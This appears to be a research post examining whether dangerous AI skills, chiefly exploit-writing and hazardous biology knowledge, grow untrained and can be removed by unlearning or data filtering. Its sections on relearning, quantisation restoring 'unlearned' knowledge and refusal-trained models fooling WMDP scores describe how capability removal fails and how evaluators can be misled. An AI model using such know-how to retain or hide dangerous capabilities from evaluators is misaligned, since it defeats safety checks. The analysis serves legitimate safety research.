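If the probability that the skills are not separate starts at 75%, a failed attempt to remove only one of them would raise it to about 93%, assuming the tools would succeed 80% of the time on separate skills. If the tools would succeed only 20% of the time on separate skills, a failure would raise the probability to just 78%.

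## Do dangerous skills grow without being trained?

Dangerous skills can grow without being trained, at least in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet the model wrote 99 complete exploits on a benchmark where the previous Opus model had written two. The skill grew unevenly. Opus 5 found software flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but was considerably worse at turning them into working exploits.

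The third premise of the argument against selective removal is that dangerous skills draw on the same ability as harmless ones. If so, they should improve whenever that ability does, even if no one trains the model in them.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely hazardous knowledge follows general capability. They ranked 26 chat models by the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 70.8% of the variance in those scores. They compared the ranking with the models' scores on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether unlearning has worked.

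| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs, because they give a model a higher safety score when it knows less.

Hazardous knowledge seems to follow the general factor about as closely as the ordinary benchmarks that define it. If a component explains 70.8% of the variance, a benchmark's typical correlation with it is √0.708, or 0.84, which is similar to the correlations for hazardous knowledge. The comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues correlated ranks rather than scores. Their method doesn't produce high correlations for everything. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, correlated with general capability at between −0.28 and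 −0.43.

These results are dated, and the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to the best open models of early 2024. Such a wide range raises correlations. WMDP also tests knowledge, and answering a question about an exploit is much easier than writing an exploit. Given the high correlation with training compute, the explanation may simply be that larger models retain more of their training data, including the hazardous parts. That would produce the same correlations without any shared ability to reason.

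For recent models, the closest equivalents are trends over time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into one index. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Mythos models are also above the trend on a similar index of general capability that Anthropic keeps. Cyber skill and general capability therefore seem to have jumped together, although one jump is much weaker evidence than a correlation across dozens of models.

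The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Biology is a poorer test of whether skills grow untrained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports large gains over Opus 4.8 on automated tests of chemical and biological risk. Opus 5 did about as well on them as Mythos 5, although Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. But Anthropic also presents bioinformatics, protein design and organic chemistry as useful capabilities of its models, and it does not claim to have withheld training in biology. The gains might come from general ability,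 deliberate work on the life sciences, or both.

### Cyber skill as a by-product

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's cyber skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", as quoted by the blogger harshitrathod (2026). The model succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 security puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

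AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving quickly. GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 52.4% and 48.6%.

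The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. The similar results from two companies' models are consistent with this view, but also with both companies having trained their models on cyber tasks. AISI tests finished models, so its scores alone can't show how a model acquired a skill.

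Anthropic's smaller models are a better comparison, because the company describes its policy on cyber training for several of them. Anthropic says that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, probably emerged from general capability rather than targeted training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8.

On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Sonnet 5 wrote no complete exploits, Opus 4.8 wrote two and Opus 5 wrote 99. The two Opus models came out eight weeks apart, going by the dates on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 (May 28) and for Opus 5 (July 24). Withholding training on a skill therefore doesn't keep it at a fixed level, since a weak model may have almost none of the skill while a stronger model under the same policy has a lot.

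The increase from two to 99 doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so it is the clearest evidence here that a dangerous skill can grow without training aimed at it. It doesn't show that a single general ability was responsible. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 across the board, but some of its largest gains were in agentic coding, and practice at understanding and repairing large programs may build skills that exploit-writing also needs. If so, the increase would reflect a strong overlap between two related skills, and would be little evidence of what exploit-writing shares with, say, legal work.

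### How much of the gap did Opus 5 close?

Anthropic says it left cyber training out of Opus 5, but the model has almost the same general capability as Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. If cyber skills depended only on general capability, the two models should do about equally well on cyber tests.

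We can measure how close Opus 5 came by treating Opus 4.8 as the starting point:

gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

A value of 0% means Opus 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, and 100% means it matched Mythos 5. For complete exploits on ExploitBench, for example, the value is (99 − 2)/(132 − 2), or 75%.

The comparison covers four of the five cyber tests that Anthropic reports for Opus 5. It leaves out ExploitGym, where the result depends on the time limit. Anthropic turned the safeguards off, so the scores reflect the models' underlying skills:

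- OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 targets in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without hints and take it as far towards an exploit as it can.
- Firefox 147 starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, and the model has 250 runs in which to turn them into exploits.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It awards up to 16 points for progress towards a complete exploit, and each model has 410 runs.
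- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates whole operations in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average points | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
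| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The figures range from 31% to 99%, whereas we would expect them all to be near 100% based on the general index. On each of the three tests with two measures, Opus 5 closed more of the gap in partial success than in complete exploits. In the one-factor equation, Opus 5 has a negative residual on exploit-writing compared with Mythos 5, meaning it is worse at this skill than its general level predicts.

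The OSS-Fuzz percentage for complete exploits is based on only 17 successes, split 4 to 13 between the two models. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in 20. CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges, which is too few to give a precise result. The Firefox result is much more reliable, with 131 complete exploits against 221 in the same number of runs.

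The choice of scale also matters. Going from 1% to 10% may be a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 59%, but both count as nine points in the formula. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, Opus 5 closed 91% of the gap in complete exploits on ExploitBench rather than 75%. The figures for Firefox and CyScenarioBench change by less than five points. The deficit in exploit-writing is therefore real, but no single percentage describes its size.

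The 99% for finding flaws may be too high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, reports that it completed 17 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, more than either earlier model, but found flaws on only 78.7% of targets. The three models therefore scored within 1.3 points of one another at finding flaws, though their exploit skills differed widely. The remaining targets may be too hard or too unclear for any current model, in which case the test can't show whether Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5. In November, Anthropic said that its next model had improved at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), so the skill itself had probably not reached a limit.

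Other evidence suggests that general-purpose models find flaws more easily than they exploit them. Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE claims some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, whose code is heavily checked, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them.

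AISI's results complicate the picture. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish:

- On a simulated company network, Opus 5 reached the final goal in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- On a similar network with basic defences, it got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, however, it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models.
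- On a simulated industrial system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished this range.

AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, which suggests that Opus 5 had closed nearly the whole gap. But on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations, it had closed 41% of the gap.

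Differences between the tests could explain this. AISI's ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody responds to the attack. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and defences that react. Combining known weaknesses may depend mostly on planning and persistence, which Opus 5 has from its general training. Even so, these results mean we can't treat weak exploit-writing as a reliable sign that a model is safe, since an attacker who finds an old password may not need a new exploit.

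### Did the missing training cause the deficit?

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it deliberately made Opus 5 weaker at writing exploits by avoiding training on offensive cyber tasks. If that is right, leaving out direct practice is a mild form of selective removal that works, since it made the model considerably worse at one dangerous skill without visibly reducing its general capability. But comparing two finished models can't establish that avoiding this training caused the weakness, because the models differ in more than their cyber training.

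One difference is size. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 costs more because it is a larger model than Opus, and Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5. A larger model can hold more specialised knowledge, which may matter more for writing exploits than for most of the benchmarks in the general index.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also seem to differ in how well they use extra time. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real flaws, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind when both had six hours. Mythos 5 may be better at sustained work on hard problems in any subject. Giving up too early doesn't seem to explain much of Opus 5's deficit, since its average ExploitBench score rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 points when the software prompted it to keep trying.

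Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is a more serious problem for the explanation. If nobody explicitly trained that model's cyber skills, a model can become very good at exploits without such training. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of skills like exploit development. When it launched Mythos 5, it reported CyScenarioBench scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had therefore covered 63% of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, compared with 41% for Opus 5 in the later test. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both scored higher the second time. Still, if Mythos Preview got that far without cyber training, the lack of it probably doesn't explain all of Opus 5's deficit.

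The two statements may also mean different things. A company could honestly say that it did not explicitly train a skill even if its ordinary programming tasks included some security work. It could then remove that work when training a later model. Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 don't establish whether Mythos 5 had cyber training. If it did, that training may account for some of the remaining gap. Otherwise, the gap must come from size or some other difference, and Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits also grew without targeted training.

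Opus 5 shows only what happens when a developer leaves out direct practice, which is a weaker step than filtering the data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but not removing text about security. The model was presumably trained on a lot of text about software flaws and exploits before any practical training began. Text from other models could also have passed on some of their cyber skill.

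Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5's cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvements is therefore plausible but hard for outsiders to check. The company could test it by training the same model with and without cyber tasks and comparing the two versions on the benchmarks above, which would show how much training on those tasks adds. Measuring how much of the remaining skill comes from security material in the training text would require a third version, trained on text without that material.

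### Later models

Mythos 5.1 wrote complete exploits in 222 of its 410 runs on ExploitBench and in 98.0% of its runs on Firefox, far ahead of Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the report. Its general capability had risen too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on most work.

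Anthropic does not repeat its earlier statement about avoiding cyber training in its summary of the cyber results for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic kept to that policy, an Opus model caught up at exploit-writing within two months without direct practice, and leaving out the practice only delayed the skill. If Anthropic dropped the policy, the improvement may come from the training, and we can learn little from Opus 5.5 about how far the skill grows without it.

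Less expensive models are following the best ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, was the first Sonnet to have the cyber limits that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, had written no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of the challenges on CyScenarioBench. The stricter limits reflect Anthropic's judgement about risk rather than a measured skill, but the company evidently no longer thought a mid-range model was too weak to need them.

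## Can a dangerous skill be deleted from a trained model?

Researchers can remove much of the dangerous knowledge from a trained model while leaving its general knowledge almost intact. The removal mainly harms the model's knowledge of closely related harmless subjects, whereas damage to a single shared ability would lower its performance on every subject. It is much less clear whether anyone can delete a practical skill, such as writing exploits, because nearly all the experiments test what a model knows rather than what it can do.

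### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues used, and a method for removing such knowledge. In the conference version of the paper, the test has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the researchers asked about knowledge close to the truly hazardous kind, such as its precursors and components.

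The RMU method (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Each layer uses the activations from the one before, so if an early layer produces nonsense whenever the text is about pathogens, the later layers have little usable information.

The developer first collects two sets of text. The forget text consists of research papers in biology and passages from public software projects, chosen because they resemble the hazardous material. The retain text comes from Wikipedia. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one fairly early layer, and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

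forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖a_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖a_new(t) − a_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a_new(t) and a_old(t) are the activations on token t of the model being trained and of its frozen copy, and the squared double bars denote squared distance. The first term pulls the activations on all forget text towards the same large, meaningless vector, whose size depends on c. The second penalises any change in activations on ordinary text, and α sets the strength of that penalty. For Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200, and the training changed weights in only three neighbouring layers.

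An earlier version of the method steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction hardly mattered, and that the method worked by making the activations very large.

Neither the forget loss nor the retain loss distinguishes dangerous biology from the rest of biology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for possible use in the retain loss, but RMU did better with Wikipedia, because text too close to the forget domain tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The training therefore protected general prose but gave no special protection to harmless biology and computing, the subjects most at risk.

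### Where the damage fell

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after RMU. The models are old and weak by current standards, but few later studies report results for as many neighbouring subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (targeted) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (targeted) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
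| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

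If we count only the part of each score above 25%, Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its score in hazardous biology, 97% in ordinary virology, half in computer security, 11% in college biology and 3% on MMLU as a whole.

These losses are very uneven. If RMU had lowered one ability that every subject uses, college biology and chemistry scores should have fallen a lot too. The pattern looks more like the shared-parts case described earlier, provided that related subjects share many more parts than distant ones.

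The MMLU average is a poor guide to such losses. Virology accounts for 166 of its 14,042 questions, so Zephyr's sharp drop in virology accuracy lowered the average by only about 0.3 points.

Other methods did far more general damage to the same model. One called SSD, which weakens the weights that seem most important for the forget text, cut Zephyr's score on hazardous biology by 13.5 points and its MMLU score by 17.4. RMU cut the same scores by 32.5 and 1.0 points. The general damage therefore came from the method, though someone who had tried only SSD could easily have concluded that hazardous biology depends on general ability.

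Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove harmless school subjects from Zephyr. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%, but removing law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. How much removing one subject harms a related one evidently depends on the pair. Both tests used the same model, so its overall level of ability can't explain the difference.

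### Why close neighbours suffer

Harmless and hazardous virology knowledge may be too intertwined for any method to separate, or RMU may be too imprecise to separate them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) provides evidence that much of the problem is RMU's imprecision.

Researchers made a small model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. By their measure, the same change to the weights weakened the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact. More distant facts, such as that salt contains sodium, weakened about 10% as much. There are many ways to make "Paris" a less likely answer. The model can lose the fact itself, or it can lose part of what it knows about the word "capital", which weakens what it knows about every other capital too.

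CIR tries to avoid this by leaving alone whatever many texts have in common. It applies principal component analysis, the technique that extracts a general factor from benchmark scores, to the model's activations on the forget text. The leading components are the directions that recur across many passages. The method subtracts the mean and then 24 of these components:

a_specific = a − Σ (a · PCᵢ) PCᵢ

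where a is the activation after subtracting the mean, and PCᵢ is the i-th component. It does the same with 36 components of the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts the weights. Only what is left over, which should be specific to the fact, goes into the change.

This comes close to a direct test of whether hazardous facts depend on general machinery. Sondej and Yang found that avoiding the common directions made removal cleaner and more lasting. If the facts existed only in those directions, avoiding them should have barely affected the facts. They ran CIR on Llama-3.1-8B until the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, two established methods, Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference, lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the researchers let those two run until the error had risen by 3%. After further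 training, CIR's remaining reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the better baseline in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity.

The ratios are less impressive than they sound. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a factor of 80 means the baseline's lasting reduction in biology was at most 1.25 points. A simpler version of CIR, without any retain text, ended up at 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above guessing. Error on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of virology.

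A more important limit is that CIR removed facts. Sondej and Yang started with a version of WMDP after earlier researchers had dropped the questions that test skill. They suspect that their approach would not carry over directly to tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the relevant directions are common to many texts. Skill at reading unfamiliar code probably has the same problem.

Some of the entanglement comes from how a model learned its material. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small models on invented biographies, then tried to remove single facts. This was much harder when the training text put those facts in the same passage as facts the model should keep than when the same facts each had their own sentence. Real textbooks mix hazardous and harmless virology on the same page, so a model trained on them may be harder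 to edit than it needed to be.

Newer methods also do better than RMU on the same models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU's on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy, for both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. Removing dangerous skills therefore doesn't have to reduce general ability as much as RMU did.

### Two uses of the same knowledge

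The hardest case is knowledge that has both a harmful and a harmless use. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark for this case with 2,583 pairs of questions and answers on 68 concepts. Each pair applies one concept, such as social engineering, in both a harmful and a harmless way. They trained models on both kinds of answer, then tried to remove the harmful kind with four unlearning methods, including RMU.

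Removing the harmful answers often removed the harmless ones too. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, reduced Qwen-2.5-3B's overlap with the harmful answers from 0.68 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced the overlap with the harmless answers from 0.70 to 0.09, below the 0.18 measured before the model was trained on either set. In general, the methods separated harmful and harmless uses less well than a model trained only on the harmless answers. Their performance depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

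That last finding is the best evidence here that some dangerous knowledge is harder to remove than other dangerous knowledge, whichever method is used. But the experiment was a severe test, because the models had just learned both kinds of answer together, in matching style and length, which is close to the situation Wu and colleagues found most difficult.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses the harmless half of these pairs as protection. The method records a model's activations on harmless questions and finds the few directions that account for 95% of their strength. It then removes hazardous text with changes to the weights that have no effect along those directions. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, so there was plenty of room for unlearning.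 The results of the version that uses training were mixed:

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 100% → 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 99.6% → 99.8% |

Three of the models kept nearly all their hazardous knowledge. Qwen answered 3.9% of harmful requests, down from 22.5%, but its knowledge was suppressed rather than deleted. Granite lost 77% of its above-chance score in cybersecurity, but also 73% on MMLU.

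Granite's result supports the argument from a single shared ability, and anyone who defends that argument should cite it. I would not put much weight on the result, because RMU had already removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr without such a loss, and because Ronchetti's method protects only what resembles the harmless questions. The measure in the table's last column counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is wrong. Granite therefore still succeeded on almost every harmless request after losing most of its measurable general knowledge, which should worry anyone who relies on similar measures.

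*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes blocking hazardous answers while leaving the knowledge in the weights. Its method, Token Inoculation, trains a model to produce these answers only after a special marker, which users never receive, and to refuse otherwise. The study is still useful because it compares the method with RMU on a fairly recent model, Qwen2.5-14B, and uses virology as the harmless neighbouring subject.

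RMU lowered this model's score on hazardous biology from 79.2% to 22.9%. The average over general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 72.7%. Judging by the combined scores Lee and colleagues report, RMU seems to have kept about two-thirds of the original virology score, and Token Inoculation about nine-tenths. When the questions had no answer options, RMU cut the share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4% on hazardous questions and from 34.3% to 24.7% on virology questions.

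Virology performance therefore fell much less than it had in 2024. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings using a score that rewards keeping virology performance, which nobody had done for Zephyr. They also found that refusals were more selective when the model had learned more of the hazardous material, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. This knowledge apparently helps a model distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones, which is a reason to prefer blocking when the weights are secure.

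Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closest to a selective removal. They set to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. For the smallest model, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge largely held up, and the biggest drop was in following instructions.

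This result does not show that a dangerous skill was removed. The weights that the researchers identified from requests for malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which require quite different knowledge. These weights seem to share a role in producing harmful answers. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks. The separation also appeared mainly in models with safety training, so it is partly a product of that training.

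When Orgad and colleagues tried the same technique on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the rest. This is consistent with CIR's results, because a single weight can help store many facts. Sondej and Yang found that protecting other facts weight by weight worked poorly, with side effects about a third as large as the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of weights reduced the side effects to 5% of the intended effect, which suggests that knowledge that looks inseparable with one method can be fairly separable with another.

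### Hidden or deleted?

Unlearned skills usually return after modest further training, and Li and colleagues found that this was true of RMU.

When an unlearned skill returns quickly with further training, the unlearning may only have hidden the knowledge, so the quick return is not necessarily evidence of a general factor. In some studies, models recovered facts that were not in the new training material, which is hard to explain unless the models had kept those facts.

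In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that whatever a model lost before its general error rose by 0.1% stayed lost after further training, while most of what it lost later could be recovered. They argue that the later stages of unlearning damaged general representations that the hazardous facts depend on, rather than the facts themselves. Ordinary training repairs those representations, which makes the facts usable again. If they are right, the damage to general ability and the quick return of hazardous knowledge have the same cause, and a more selective method would reduce both.

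Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that this alone could restore several percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology that unlearning had removed. Several unlearning methods spread their changes over billions of weights, and most of the changes were far smaller than the rounding step, so rounding erased them. The methods that survived compression had mostly removed very little, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average. When the researchers pushed those methods harder, hazardous knowledge fell to chance, but MMLU accuracy also fell to between 20% and 30%.

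To tell hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge, Sadhu and colleagues trace which connections inside the model contribute to its answers, before and after unlearning. Their measure is

divergence = Σ |s_before − s_after| / Σ |s_before|

where s is the contribution of one connection and the sums cover the circuit that originally produced the hazardous answers. A value near 0 means that the circuit is intact and something else is blocking its output. A value near 1 means that the circuit has stopped working as it did, although general damage to the model can also produce a high value. Their own method confines its changes to that circuit and makes each one large enough to survive rounding. It kept MMLU accuracy within three points of the original, and compression made the model forget slightly more.

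They also argue that RMU leaves the circuit intact, but they did not measure this, and they wrongly describe RMU as making no changes to the weights. Li and colleagues' evidence is mixed. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which suggests deletion. But RMU had altered only three layers, and the skill came back with further training, so Li and colleagues suspected that the method obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

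A fair test would compare the unlearned model with an otherwise identical one that had never seen the hazardous material. Both would have the same general ability, so it should help them equally in learning the skill. If the unlearned model regained the skill with a tenth of the training the other needed, the obvious explanation would be that traces of it remained in the weights. If both needed the same amount of training, the knowledge had been removed, and their learning speed would show how much general ability contributes.

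A skill's slow return doesn't prove that it was deleted. Ronchetti reports that Qwen3.5-4B regained nothing in 100 steps of further training, but the model had lost only about one percentage point on WMDP to begin with, so it had little to regain.

### What a low test score can hide

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 28.2% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. With about 2,000 questions, that is more than three standard errors above guessing. The model may have kept some knowledge or been good at ruling out unlikely options.

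Sondej and Yang found signs that skill at taking tests may explain part of a recovered score. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose again after further training, compared with 14% of the other questions. These figures are rough because there were only 28 questions in all. Still, a capable model could recover part of its score by noticing such patterns, and an evaluator would then mistake test-taking skill for remaining knowledge of cyberattacks. General ability does support test-taking skill, but that skill is harmless.

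Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. One training objective that Sondej and Yang tried stopped the model from recalling hazardous answers, but the model could still pick them out of a list. A multiple-choice test would understate the effect of the removal on such a model.

The opposite error, concluding that a skill is gone when it remains, is more dangerous. RMU reduced Qwen2.5-14B's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to chance, and most of the model's free answers were wrong. Lee and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether each free answer contained specific, actionable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answer contained such detail, at least one judge found it in 38.7% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 88.7% for the original model and 8.5% for Token Inoculation. Some of that detail may have been false, and the judges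 could have been too strict. Even so, the chance score did not show that the model could no longer give hazardous answers.

Lost knowledge alone can't explain a WMDP score well below 25%, because a model that knows nothing can still get about 25% by guessing. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only to refuse, it scored 1.9%, though it had presumably forgotten nothing. An evaluator looking only at scores would rank it higher for knowledge removal than every model that had actually lost some knowledge.

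Li and colleagues warned that WMDP could give a false sense of safety. They checked it against a private set of more hazardous biology questions, and an early version of RMU lowered accuracy on those too, which suggests the removal reached beyond the published questions. But four-option questions can't show whether a model could carry out a long task in which each step depends on the last. The unlearning studies use questions and written answers, and their models are far weaker than Claude Opus 5.

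## Does leaving the skill out of training work better?

Leaving a subject out of training usually works better than deleting it afterwards. Models trained without the material do badly on that subject and about as well as usual on most others, and in most experiments they take longer to relearn it than unlearned models do. Their gap on that subject with ordinary models of the same size also widens as both get larger. If one general ability improved every skill, larger models should need the missing material less. But most of this evidence concerns facts rather than practical skills, and relearning still takes little training.

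### How a filter works

A training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use a classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted subject. They then drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold removes nearly all the hazardous documents but also many harmless ones.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. They had no labelled examples, so they asked language models to write some and used these to compare several classifiers. A large model given a written description of harmful content was the most accurate, but running it on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used a much smaller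 model they had trained to do the filtering. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. The reduction in WMDP accuracy is well outside the margin of error, but the unfiltered model had very little of this knowledge to remove.

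Chen and colleagues also tried having the large model recheck flagged documents. This should have made the filter more precise, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The large model had done best on the artificial examples, which apparently differed too much from real documents. So when a skill survives filtering, the classifier is a likelier first suspect than general ability.

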